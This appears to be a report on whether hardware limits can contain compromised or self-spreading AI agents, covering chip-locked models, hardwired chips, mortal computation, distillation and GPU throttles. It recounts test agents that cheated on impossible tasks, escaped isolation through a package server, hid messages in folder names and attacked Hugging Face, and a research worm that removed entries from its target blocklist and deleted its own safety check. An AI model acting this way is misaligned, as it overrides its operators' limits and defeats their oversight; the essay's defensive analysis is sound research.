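In the paper, a run averaged 66 attempts in seven days. If the model was the bottleneck throughout, an attacker with a single A100 would manage roughly 20 attempts a week and capture roughly seven hosts. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because there were few agents to serve early in a run. Guan and colleagues warn that their spread times may be optimistic for an attacker who starts with one capable machine. A shortage of GPUs gives defenders more time, even when it doesn't stop the worm.

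### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used remote machines to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents began looking for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

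According to a technical report that OpenAI published in August, these agents worked from containers in OpenAI's research environment. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the parts of its system that process datasets. They installed a small script on these workers that checked a public dataset every five seconds for new commands, executed them and uploaded the results to the same dataset. The agents didn't need a direct connection to the captured workers, because both the agents and the workers could read and write the same files.

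The published accounts imply that the models ran on OpenAI's computers the whole time. OpenAI (2026) says in its first statement that the models used a substantial amount of inference compute while operating in its sandboxed testing environment. On 25 July it stopped all inference with the research model, which it could do because it controlled the machines. OpenAI lists passwords and other credentials, private data and four code repositories among what the agents took from Hugging Face, but no model weights. The agents didn't need to copy their models anywhere, and there is no sign that they did.

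Limiting the hardware at Hugging Face would have made little difference. The script had to fetch short commands and run them, which a far weaker computer could also do.

Remote inference has one advantage for defenders, because whoever runs the model can switch it off. Hugging Face could remove the intruders from its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. This safeguard depends on the operator recognising the problem and wanting to stop the model, which a criminal operator would not. On 27 June, before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in the research environment, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, a week after the main attack.

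### Outbreaks that need both kinds of machine

Weak machines can also affect whether an outbreak grows or dies out. The earlier estimate of how many new copies each copy produces treated all machines alike. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, calculates how harmful instructions spread among two classes of AI agents. Neither class could sustain an outbreak alone, but infections passing back and forth between them make it grow by a factor of 1.092 per generation. External isolation and controls on what can persist reduce the factor to 0.381. Matsuoka chose the inputs for illustration, so these figures aren't measurements.

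The same method works for GPU machines and weak machines. Suppose that each captured GPU machine leads on average to the capture of 0.5 more GPU machines and 2 weak ones, and each captured weak machine leads to 0.3 GPU machines and 0.4 weak ones. The long-run growth per generation is:

growth = [(0.5 + 0.4) + √((0.5 − 0.4)² + 4 × 2 × 0.3)] ÷ 2 ≈ 1.23

In this example, the outbreak keeps growing because weak machines lead the worm to more GPUs. If the worm couldn't use weak machines at all, only the 0.5 would remain and the outbreak would die out.

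A network owner can break that link without replacing any hardware. If a firewall blocks all traffic from cameras and office computers to the GPU machines, the 0.3 becomes zero and the growth factor falls to 0.5. The same rule stops the weak machines from sending requests to those GPUs. However, the calculation assumes that captured weak machines can always reach some model, and an infected camera might find one on the internet.

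### A worked example

Suppose a site has one server with an 80 GB GPU, 30 office computers with 16 GB of memory each, 20 Linux cameras with 128 MB each and 200 microcontrollers with 512 KB each. The machines can all reach each other and the internet. An intruder brings in an agent that uses a 27-billion-parameter model, which takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits per weight.

| Machine | Can it hold the model? | Can it run the harness? | Can it relay data or carry out commands? |
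|---|---|---|---|
| GPU server | Yes, and it can serve several agents at once | Yes | Yes |
| Office computer | Barely, at about 4 tokens a second; smaller models run better | Yes | Yes |
| Linux camera | No | Perhaps a reduced version | Yes |
| Microcontroller | No | No | Only if the intruder can change its program or send it commands it already accepts |

At first the agent can install its model on the GPU server and let the harnesses on the other machines use it. If the company already runs an open-weight model there, the agent can send its requests to that model and may not have to install anything. The microcontrollers add almost no computing power, but one of them may control a valve or a door lock, which the agent can operate through another machine.

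Removing the GPU server prevents the intruder from running a fast copy of the model at the site and using it to supply reasoning to infected machines elsewhere. But it does little to stop the agent from spreading through the site, because the harnesses on the office computers and cameras can still send requests to a model outside, perhaps on a rented GPU or a captured server at another company. They might also use a commercial model with a stolen access key. Guan and colleagues deliberately kept their worm from using stolen keys, but they expect that future worms could.

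Next, the owner cuts the outside connection. The cameras can then use a model only if an office computer runs it for them. At 4 tokens a second, one of these computers takes about seven hours to write the 100,000 tokens of a long agent task, plus the time to process the input. The office computers could also split a larger model between them. The attacker can still act, but slowly, and the owner can slow it further by choosing office computers with less memory. Any ordinary malicious code the agent left behind keeps running.

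The order of the two steps matters, because an agent with a model on the GPU server loses very little if the owner cuts the outside connection but keeps that server.

| | Outside connection open | Outside connection cut |
|---|---|---|
| **GPU server present** | The agent can use a model inside or outside the site | A model already on the server keeps working at full speed for every infected machine |
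| **GPU server removed** | Infected machines continue with a model outside | Only slow models on office computers and leftover code remain |

Limiting what an agent can work out at a site requires both removing hardware that can run a good enough model and cutting the connection to models running elsewhere. Either measure alone gives much less than half the protection of both, because the agent can still use whichever source of inference remains.

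### What cutting the connection involves

Remote inference needs so little bandwidth that it is hard to be sure a site has no connection capable of supporting it. An old telephone modem at 9,600 bits a second can send a 2-kilobyte result in under two seconds. A forgotten mobile modem in a machine or a manufacturer's remote maintenance line would be enough.

An AI system can also use indirect connections. OpenAI's test containers had no direct access to the internet, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that server and used it to reach the internet. They also left messages for one another in the names of the server's folders. OpenAI has since removed the server from that environment.

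Guan and colleagues also had to supply packages to isolated machines. They filled a store with the necessary files before the experiment, then blocked the store and the laboratory's servers from contacting the internet, so requests for any other file failed. The worm never got out, but its model was much weaker than OpenAI's, so the same setup might not have held the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Still, if a machine must be offline, it is safer to keep every service it can use offline too.

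Software on the infected machine can't enforce the rule either. The Toronto worm carried a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack, and in several cases the agent removed its target's address from the list. It also deleted a safety check that kept new copies from starting. The barriers outside the virtual machines held because the agent had no control there. At an ordinary site, the equivalent is a separate firewall or an unplugged cable.

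For some devices, a one-way link is a reasonable compromise. A sensor can send its readings out through equipment that physically can't carry anything back, so an outside model can't send it commands by that route. The link doesn't help if the sensor needs software updates or remote adjustments, which have to travel inwards.

Machines also stay infected after their connection is cut. In two of their runs, Guan and colleagues found that the agent had set its copy to restart automatically, although nobody had asked it to. In another run, which they excluded from the results, the agent had found administrator passwords that the team had packaged with the worm by mistake. After 80 hours the researchers shut down every copy except one they had missed. That copy still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the network again. An owner who reconnects a site after an attack without checking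 every camera takes the same risk.

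## Can a model be made to run only on the hardware it was built for?

A developer can change a model so that it works only on chosen hardware, instead of filling a network with weak machines. A copy on any other machine would be useless, however much memory that machine had. Most of the work on this has a commercial motive. A phone or car that runs a model has to store it, and a competitor who can access the storage can copy the file. But a technique that keeps a competitor from running a stolen model would also keep the model from running on a machine it had broken into.

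Each method can be tested against two cases. In the first, a thief has only the model's file. In the second, a hostile program, possibly the model's own agent, is already running on the authorised device. The second case matters more for containment, because an AI system that turns against its operators starts out on hardware that can run it.

### Soft locks

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) proposed two types of hardware locking. A soft lock lets the model run anywhere but makes it slow or inaccurate on unauthorised hardware. A hard lock reduces the model to random guessing on such hardware.

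Soft locks exploit differences between chips. Only some accelerators can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers. Some also run faster on a pruned model, one whose developer has set the least useful weights to zero, because they can skip the zeros. The share of weights that are zero is called the model's sparsity. Nvidia's A100 can both calculate with 4-bit numbers and skip zeros, while Google's TPU v4i can do neither.

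To lock a model to one level of sparsity, Clifford and colleagues train it a little further with a special loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = error at the authorised sparsity + λ × (ε − error at the unauthorised sparsity)²

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest when the model's error at the unauthorised sparsity equals ε, which the developer sets high, and λ is the weight on this term. The paper uses λ = 1 and ε = 5. With the usual measure of error, a value of 5 means the model typically gives the right answer a probability of less than one per cent. The same loss can lock a model to a number format if the format replaces the sparsity.

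In the tests, the full model was the authorised version and pruned versions were unauthorised. A small image classifier with ten categories scored 93 per cent in full and about 10 per cent, no better than chance, with half its weights removed. BERT, an older language model, fell from 92 per cent to 49 on a task with two possible answers. Locks against quantisation also worked when the unauthorised format had fewer bits, cutting accuracy on the smaller of the two classifiers from about 90 per cent to between 18 and 28. A lock between two 8-bit formats failed because it cut the model's accuracy to 47 per cent on the authorised format and only six points further on the other.

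Quantisation locks could help with containment, because a thief who can't quantise a model from 16 bits per weight to 4 needs about four times as much memory to run it. But Clifford and colleagues tested their locks only on image classifiers, and the locks may not work as well on large language models.

Someone with the file can also attack a soft lock in several ways. A chip that lacks the right circuits can imitate them in software. This roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which would hardly stop anyone. Adding random noise to the weights takes almost no computation and restored much of the accuracy in some set-ups. Retraining restored most of the accuracy after about five passes through the training data when the lock was set against 50 per cent sparsity, but it never fully repaired models locked against 5 or 25 per cent. Retraining requires suitable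 data and about as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. A hostile program on the authorised device needs none of these attacks, because the model works normally there.

### Hard locks

A hard lock uses a fingerprint, a number that software can measure on the authorised device and that comes out differently elsewhere. The developer scrambles the weights with the fingerprint and stores only the scrambled version. Each time the device loads the model, it measures its fingerprint again and unscrambles the weights. Clifford and colleagues suggest three fingerprints:

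| Fingerprint | What the software measures | Machines that share it | Length | Chance of a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How many cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly | Cards built around the same chip, such as the RTX 3090 and RTX A6000 | At most 20 bits | Under 0.1% |
| Rounding errors | Tiny numerical errors in a series of calculations | GPUs of the same model with the same software version | Up to 2 bits per convolution, a common image-processing step | About 5% (estimate) |
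| Memory pattern | The values in a chip's static memory when the power comes on | One individual chip, or a wider group if the developer chooses | Over 256 bits | About 5% (estimate) |

The paper also compares three ways of scrambling the weights. Standard AES encryption hides the weights completely, but it makes wrong guesses easy to spot, because real weights cluster around zero while the wrong key produces numbers spread evenly over the whole range. Shuffling the weights into a different order avoids this, because any order has the same overall statistics. The third method transforms the weights so that they are evenly spread, then encrypts them. Every key then produces plausible weights, so the attacker has to run the model to find out whether a guess was right. With all three methods, a small test model kept its 95.4 per cent accuracy with the right fingerprint and fell to 10 per cent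 with a wrong one.

The time needed to try every possible fingerprint is:

cracking time = time per guess × 2^(bits in the fingerprint)

On the test model, each guess took 0.3 seconds for plain encryption, 1.3 for encryption after the transformation and 2.7 for shuffling. One processor would need about 4, 16 or 33 days, respectively, to try every 20-bit clock fingerprint. At the same rate, unscrambling a 27-billion-parameter model would take 12 minutes per guess even with plain encryption, so 100 processors would need three months to try every fingerprint. An attacker might save time by testing each guess on a small piece of the file. Trying every 256-bit fingerprint would take far longer than the age of the universe.

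These estimates assume that the attacker has no access to the target hardware, which is a weak assumption for a clock lock. Anyone with the same type of card can measure the fingerprint, and Clifford and colleagues publish the values for eight cards. A thief with a model locked to the A100 could rent an A100 for a dollar or two, unscramble the weights once and then run them on any hardware.

The memory pattern offers a much stronger lock. When static memory (SRAM) receives power, each cell settles at 0 or 1, and tiny manufacturing differences make most cells settle the same way every time. Engineers call such a feature a physical unclonable function, or PUF. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) surveys 37 designs that software can read on existing devices without hardware changes. In the SRAM designs, two chips typically disagree on about half of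 their bits, while repeated readings of one chip disagree on up to about 10 per cent. Even one wrong bit in an encryption key makes the decrypted weights unusable, so the device needs error correction to recover the same key each time. It also has to read the pattern during startup, before other data overwrites it.

Hard locks add no storage, and the device does extra work only when it loads the model. But Clifford and colleagues warn that "none of the mechanisms described in this paper on their own provide security". They designed the locks to supplement encryption and protected hardware, and they assume that attackers cannot physically reach the authorised device.

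They also fail against a hostile program that controls the device. Once the weights are unscrambled in ordinary memory, such a program can copy them, and the copy runs anywhere. Li and Merchant cite earlier work that exploited the same weakness in apps, including a tool that automatically finds and extracts the models inside them.

### Keeping the key inside the chip

A stronger design never puts unencrypted weights where other software can reach them. *Tessera* (2026) describes one for small accelerators that share memory with an ordinary processor. The manufacturer burns a private key into each chip, where only a separate security unit can use it. For each model, the developer encrypts the weights with a new 256-bit key, then encrypts that key so that only one chip's security unit can recover it. The accelerator decrypts the weights as they arrive and keeps them in internal memory, which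 a hardware barrier stops the main processor from reading.

A thief who takes the file would have to break modern encryption to read it. A hostile program on the main processor can't copy the readable weights unless it finds a flaw in the security unit or the barrier. But the device needs the right hardware from the start. Clifford and colleagues list protected execution, the general term for such isolated areas, as a feature of Nvidia's H100 but not of the A100. Li and Merchant add that secure memory is often too small and that few mobile products use this approach for AI models.

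Hardware Protected Neural Networks (HPNN), which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2020, avoid decryption altogether. Each neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through a simple function. HPNN attaches one bit of a secret key to each of a set of chosen neurons:

output = f(total) if the key bit is 0, and f(−total) if it is 1

The developer trains the model with these sign changes in place, so the weights work correctly only on a chip that makes the same changes. The file never needs unscrambling, and a hostile program that copies it from memory still lacks the key.

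Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *LLA* that using HPNN with a wrong key damaged large language models only slightly in most of their tests. Language models are so redundant that changing randomly chosen neurons has little effect. Changing the few neurons that produce unusually large values does much more damage, so LLA, their replacement for HPNN, targets those. It first mixes their values together so that no single value reveals the key. A small circuit in the accelerator then rearranges the mixed values in an order set by the key. The developer can apply LLA to a finished model without retraining it.

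With a wrong key, LLA made all four test models, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters, unusable. A 7,168-bit key increased the amount of arithmetic by less than 0.1 per cent. The researchers then tried to find the key by comparing the locked model's outputs with those of a working one and adjusting their guess. They recovered the positions of at most 86 per cent of the protected neurons with the shortest key and 38 per cent with the longest. The same attack recovered every bit of an HPNN-style key on one model.

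The results are encouraging, but each attack was limited to two hours on a workstation with one graphics card, and a serious attacker would use more time and computing power. The tests also didn't use a chip with the new circuit built in. Developers can't lock a model to an accelerator this way until chipmakers add something like that circuit.

Even a perfect lock of this kind only stops the model from moving. A hostile agent on the authorised device can still use the model, and infected machines elsewhere can send it inference requests.

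### Chips with one model's weights built in

In February 2026 the Canadian start-up Taalas announced the HC1, a chip with one model's weights built into its circuits. It runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. By the company's own measurements, the chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, so a long agent task of 100,000 tokens would take about six seconds.

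The HC1 is this fast because it doesn't have to fetch the weights from separate memory for each token. According to Taalas, the chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres of silicon, about as large as chips get. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the company's founder, Ljubisa Bajic, admits that compressing the weights to 3 and 6 bits made the model somewhat worse, and that the model was never close to the leading ones. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the chip a technology demonstrator.

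Users can still set how much text the model handles at once and add low-rank adapters (LoRAs), small sets of extra weights whose results the chip adds to those of the fixed ones. Any other change to the model needs a new chip, which Taalas says takes two months. Adapters are ordinary data, and an intruder who can replace one can change how the model behaves, so building the weights into the chip doesn't entirely prevent tampering.

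Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, designed a much larger system for OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. Building a separate multiplier for every weight would require about $6 billion worth of photomasks, the stencils that chipmakers use to print circuits. Their solution relies on the fact that a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values. For each neuron, the chip sends every input along a wire to one of 16 regions, one per value. Each region adds up its inputs and multiplies the total once:

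a × x₁ + a × x₂ + a × x₃ = a × (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

The pattern of wires therefore stores the weights. Only a few layers of wiring differ from one chip to the next, which makes the masks far cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would hold the model and produce about 250,000 tokens a second, spread over as many as 216 texts at once. The first system would cost $184 million, and each later change of weights would cost $44.3 million. Nobody has built it, so these figures come from circuit designs and simulations. They estimate $38 million for an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is at least close to the $30 million Taalas says it spent on its first product.

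Hardwiring a model into a chip doesn't stop a thief who has its weights file from running it on other hardware. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss and run them on a GPU. Even a secret model would exist as a file while its developer trained it and the chipmaker prepared the masks. A company could delete every copy afterwards, but it couldn't then make an improved version.

The protection against a hostile program is better, because software can't copy the weights if the chip has no circuit for reading them out. A program could still work out a layer's weights if the chip's other connections let it feed chosen numbers into that layer and read the results. If the connections carry only text, the model can't copy itself to another computer, and nobody can secretly put a different model on the chip. A device with such a chip and a small ordinary processor would therefore be a much safer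 host than one with a GPU.

The industry is moving away from systems that can run only one model. The chipmaker AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas for up to $2.9 billion and had completed the purchase by November, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026). AMD plans to use the technology alongside its own GPUs, and an intruder who gained access to such a combined system could run any model that fits on the GPUs. Other designers reject fixed weights because models change so often. *Exstill* (2026) describes a chip that has a model's structure built in but loads the weights as data. It can run any model with that structure, including a stolen or altered one.

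### Mortal computation

All of these methods try to restrict a model that could otherwise run anywhere. In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, described models that would never have been portable. He calls an ordinary program or set of weights "immortal" because another copy of the hardware can run it after the first fails. A mortal computation depends on the peculiarities of one device, so it "dies with the hardware", as Hinton writes in a passage quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024).

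The idea suits analogue hardware, which calculates with continuous physical quantities instead of exact digits. The current through a resistor, for instance, equals the voltage across it times its conductance. If the voltage represents an input and the conductance a weight, the circuit multiplies them using very little energy. But no two resistors are exactly alike. Engineers can correct for the differences, which takes energy, or let the network learn on the device itself. As *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains, learning can compensate for these differences, and the finished network then fits only that device.

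A model can be confined to one device only if it learns on that device. If engineers train a network on ordinary computers and then set an analogue chip to match, the original weights still exist as a file.

The standard training method, backpropagation, is hard to use on such a device because it requires an accurate description of every calculation the network performs. Hinton's alternative, the forward-forward algorithm, doesn't need one. Each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to false data, whatever the circuits in between do. *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) develops the method and presents lower energy use as a reason to accept that nobody could copy the result to millions of computers.

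*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) extends the idea to living things. It defines mortal computation as information processing that is inseparable from the physical system carrying it out. When the system fails, its knowledge, behaviour and quirks are lost with it. The paper also argues that artificial general intelligence may require taking mortal computation into account. If so, highly capable AI systems might be unable to copy themselves. But today's leading models are all digital, and the learning methods suited to analogue hardware don't necessarily match backpropagation on digital chips.

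A mortal model would do well in both tests. A thief who measured every conductance in the device would have a list of numbers that suit no other device, and a hostile program on the device couldn't send out a working copy. The protection is probably a matter of degree, though. The more alike two chips are, the better one chip's settings will work on the other, and a thief could use those settings as a starting point for further training. Someone who measured the device precisely enough could also simulate the device on a digital computer. Nobody has built a capable language model in this way, so nobody knows how hard it would be to adapt the settings to another chip or to simulate the device.

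### Learning from a tied model's outputs

None of the methods so far prevents distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers. A model tied to its hardware must still give answers to be useful, so it can act as the teacher for a student that can run anywhere.

For each piece of text, a language model produces a probability for every possible next token. If the attacker can see these probabilities, the student trains on this loss:

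loss = − sum over all tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The teacher's probabilities contain more information than its answer alone, since they show which other answers the teacher rated nearly as likely. An attacker who sees only the teacher's text can still train the student on it.

Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, fingerprint or key. Hinton suggested using it to transfer a mortal computer's knowledge before the computer fails. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that their locks don't prevent distillation, although it takes the attacker considerable resources. LLA is easier to attack, because all the weights are public and only one block of the model is locked. Li, Zhao and colleagues concede that someone with enough computing power could train a replacement for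 that block.

The faster a chip runs a model, the faster it can produce text for training another model. At 17,000 tokens a second, the HC1 could generate about 1.5 billion tokens in a day. That is roughly 6 GB of text, which a connection of less than one megabit a second could transmit in the same time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on that text would take about 7 × 10^19 operations, or some 20 hours on eight A100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed. A day's text might be enough to pass on a narrow skill to a model already trained on the language, but probably not everything the original model could do.

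Distillation requires training on capable hardware, so a hostile program on an isolated device can't complete it there. An operator can make distillation harder by hiding the model's output probabilities, limiting the number of requests and watching for unusual ones. These measures work better on a company's own servers than on a customer's device.

Distillation doesn't count as self-replication in the strict sense, because the student learns only what its training text covers and may not share the teacher's aims. An AI system can more easily set up a helper on another machine by installing an open-weight model there, as the Claude and GPT models did in the tests by Air and colleagues. Tying one model to its hardware does little to prevent this while good open-weight models are freely available.

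### Repair, updates and scale

A model tied to one machine is also harder for its owner to use. If a chip with a memory-pattern lock breaks, no other chip can read the files locked to that chip. The developer needs an unlocked master copy to make a replacement, and a thief will look for that copy. New software can change a rounding fingerprint and lock out the owner. Clifford and colleagues suggest letting locks tolerate small differences, but then an attacker has fewer fingerprints to guess.

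Hardwired models are even harder to correct. When users find a way to make an ordinary model misbehave, its developer can retrain it and send out new weights, but the owner of a hardwired chip can only use an adapter or a filter until a new chip arrives. Liu and colleagues leave adapters and error correction for future work, so a fault in the wiring of their system could leave a weight permanently wrong.

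Hardwired chips scale well in one respect. A factory can produce thousands of identical ones, each a full copy of the model, which spreads the high initial cost over all of them. The AI system's maker can therefore have more copies made, but the system itself can't make them without a factory.

A developer can train an ordinary model once and run it on any number of machines, but every mortal device has to learn for itself or from a teacher, so the cost of training can't be spread across many copies. The owner of a mortal device also can't make a backup or restore an earlier version after an attack. Safety testing is harder too, because testers usually examine one copy and assume that the others behave identically. Results from one mortal device would be much weaker evidence about the next, and an experiment that damaged the device would destroy the only copy.

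## Can hardware limits restrain an AI system that has already been compromised?

A lock that ties a model to one chip doesn't stop the model from doing harm while it runs on that chip. Operators can restrain the model by also limiting the chip, either permanently or only while they suspect something is wrong. A permanent limit is simpler, and people proposed it first.

### Keeping an AI deliberately weak

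In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the permanent approach "stunting", which means giving an AI slow hardware, little memory or restricted data. IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, summarises his doubts about it: developers who stunt an AI too much end up with just another piece of dumb software, but if they stunt it too little, it may overcome its handicaps.

In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) tried to work out how strict the limits should be. They use "artificial stupidity" to mean deliberately restricting a machine so that it does a task no better than a person. Video games already do this, for example by making computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot. Trazzi and Yampolskiy use the human brain as the yardstick for limiting an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can handle as wide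 a range of problems as a person.

| Resource | Estimate for the brain | Proposed limit for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | At most 10^15 bits, at one bit per synapse | No more than 10 GB, and perhaps as little as 10^7 bits |
| Working memory | About seven items | Two or three pointers to items in long-term storage |
| Processing delay | Up to 100 milliseconds for a complex image | Similar delays, longer for harder choices |
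| Clock speed | Rhythms of about 5 to 80 cycles a second | No figure, since a clock this slow might prevent the AI from working in real time |
| Computing power | At most 10^17 operations a second | No more than the brain's |

The 10 GB limit is meant to keep the AI from storing a copy of the English Wikipedia, which took up about 12 GB in compressed form. The delays for harder choices follow Hick's law, a finding from psychology. For a choice between n equally likely options:

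decision time = a + b × log₂(n)

Here a and b are constants measured in experiments. The second term is three times as large for eight options as for two.

Comparison with today's models shows how hard it is to choose the limits. A 14-billion-parameter model fits within 10 GB at 4 bits per weight, and a model of that size copied itself in the Fudan tests. The computing limit equals the top speed of about 300 A100s. At the same 4 bits per weight, 10^7 bits would hold a model of 2.5 million parameters, less than a third the size of the one Ngo put on a microcontroller to write children's stories. The smallest proposed storage limit therefore allows only a useless model, while the largest allows one that may be dangerous, as Bostrom's dilemma would suggest.

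Trazzi and Yampolskiy also point out that the brain may not use the most efficient methods, so an AI might do more with fewer operations. They add that limiting hardware addresses only what Bostrom calls speed superintelligence, which thinks like a person but much faster. A slow system could still reason better than any human. The limits also fail if the AI can buy computing power online, so developers would have to restrict its software as well. *Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020), a later version of the argument, calls for standardised data on human abilities, because developers can't match an AI to human limits that nobody has measured.

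One objection to hardware limits is that an AI weak enough to be safe may not be worth building. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) concedes that a system under such heavy constraints might not be generally intelligent. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader wondered what problems a slightly sub-human AI would solve. A co-author replied that people could use several of them to design safer systems, or test them in a sandbox. This use is reasonable, but it restores some of the capability that the limits removed. A group of limited systems working together is a step toward what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence, which is made up of many smaller minds.

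Stunting one AI system also does nothing to limit other developers. The notes to *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group's session on Bostrom's chapter, compare such methods to slowing down AI research, because both gain time but leave the restricted AI to be overtaken by an unrestricted one. In *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020) contrast artificial stupidity with the opposite policy of enhancing both machines and people. On that view, a superintelligence would differ from humans only in speed and memory, and technology could remove both differences. Neither policy offers much help to an operator whose AI system is already misbehaving.

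### Slowing a chip while it runs

A limit that someone can switch on avoids part of the dilemma, because the chip runs at full speed when the limit is off. Ma and Forzani, with Lauren Malek and David Wentzlaff at Princeton University, designed four such throttles for GPUs. The throttles act on how data moves through the chip and do not change its arithmetic circuits.

A GPU stores a model's weights in its main memory. The L2 cache (unrelated to the KV cache) is a much smaller, faster store between that memory and the arithmetic units. Restricting the L2 cache affects the two phases of running a model very differently.

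When the chip reads a prompt, it processes many tokens at once, and its cores repeatedly need the same blocks of data, which they normally find in the L2 cache. If the cache shrinks, new data pushes these blocks out before the cores have finished with them, and the cores have to fetch them again from main memory. Making the cache respond more slowly hardly matters in this phase, because the cores have plenty of other arithmetic to do while they wait.

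When the chip generates an answer, it reuses much less data, so a smaller cache barely slows it. But it also does little arithmetic between fetches, so any delay in the cache's response leaves the cores idle.

In the tests, each throttle cut one resource to an eighth of its normal level, except the delay throttle, which made the delay eight times longer. Performance here means one divided by the running time. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit.

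| What the throttle restricts | Performance lost when reading a prompt | Performance lost when writing an answer | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Delay of the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| How often the L2 cache can respond | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to the small memory inside each core | 63% | 17% | None |

An operator who wants to slow both phases could both shrink the cache and increase its latency. Combining throttles within one phase usually adds less than expected, because the first bottleneck hides the second. One exception occurs when the chip reads a prompt. A smaller cache then sends more requests to main memory, so slowing that memory as well compounds the slowdown.

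The added circuits are tiny. Ten thousand flip-flops take a few hundred thousand transistors, and an A100 has about 54 billion. Ma and colleagues also copied mechanisms that chipmakers already understand. The size throttle, for instance, resembles an Intel feature that reserves parts of a cache for important programs.

A throttle changes its setting in a single clock cycle, but performance takes longer to settle. Restricting the memory inside the cores takes full effect within about 5,000 cycles. Shrinking the cache takes about 80,000 cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's 1,410 MHz, because old data stays usable until new data replaces it elsewhere. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently an error by a factor of a thousand. Either delay is negligible compared with an attack that lasts hours.

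Slowing the chip's clocks is a cruder alternative to throttling the cache. Slowing the clock of the internal network that connects the cores to the cache reduced the language model's performance by 87 per cent in reading prompts and 59 per cent in writing answers. GPUs already have circuits for changing clock speeds, but a slower clock affects other programs too. The cache throttles slowed six ordinary GPU programs, including scientific and graphics work, far less than they slowed the language model. Honest users' language models on the same chip would be slowed as much as the suspected one.

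All the throttling results come from a cycle-by-cycle simulation of an A100, and nobody has built the circuits. Ma and colleagues estimated the effect on three complete models, including Llama 3 70B, by adding up the simulated running times of each model's main operations, and found the same pattern.

Their set-up differs from a compromised agent's in two ways. The simulated chip wrote answers for at least 128 users at once, and an agent with a GPU to itself might be affected differently. The texts were also at most 4,096 tokens long, while agents often work with very long inputs. Attention, the part of the model that draws on earlier text, takes up a growing share of the time as the text gets longer, and it was much less sensitive to added cache delay than the rest of the model. Agents may therefore lose less writing speed than the 80 per cent found in the simulation.

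### How much time a slowdown buys

A loss of performance translates into a longer running time as follows:

slowdown = 1 ÷ (1 − share of performance lost)

A chip that loses 80 per cent of its speed takes 5 times as long to do the same work. A model that writes 50 tokens a second drops to 10, and the 100,000 tokens of a long agent task take 2 hours and 47 minutes instead of 33 minutes. The slowed chip is still faster than many machines the model could otherwise run on. An H100's upper limit for a 27-billion-parameter model falls from 250 tokens a second to 50, compared with 4 on a modest laptop.

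An attack slows down by less than a factor of five, because the agent also copies files, installs software and waits for commands to finish. The throttle doesn't touch the ordinary processor or the network:

new duration = 5 × time spent running the model + time spent on everything else

Raj, Kundu and colleagues timed a coding agent that spent 25 to 38 per cent of its time running commands with a slower GPU and up to 65 per cent with a faster one. The table applies these shares, as a rough guide, to a three-hour attack, slightly longer than the Palisade chain of three copies took. It assumes that the throttle slows reading and writing equally.

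| Share of time spent running the model | Normal duration | Duration with the throttle on |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| 62% | 3 hours | About 10.5 hours |
| 35% | 3 hours | About 7 hours |

If the attack starts at midnight, it would normally end at three in the morning, before anyone had looked at an alert. With the throttle on from the start, it would end between seven and noon. In the extra hours, staff can cancel the passwords and access keys the agent has used, cut its network paths, and save logs and memory contents for investigators. They can also see what the agent is doing before they decide whether to stop it. The attack still succeeds later in the day if they only watch.

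A throttle that starts late delays the agent much less. If it starts two hours into a three-hour task, the last hour of work takes about two and a half to four hours. By the time the throttle starts, the agent may already have copied its target files.

### Ways around a slower chip

The agent, or a person controlling it, could try to recover the lost speed with better software. Ma and colleagues expect this to achieve little, because the programs they simulated already adjust themselves to the hardware. But they didn't have anyone try to optimise against the throttle, and DeepSeek's experience suggests caution. After the American export rules of 2022, Nvidia sold the H800 in China, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s and reduced the effect of the slower links by adapting its software to them.

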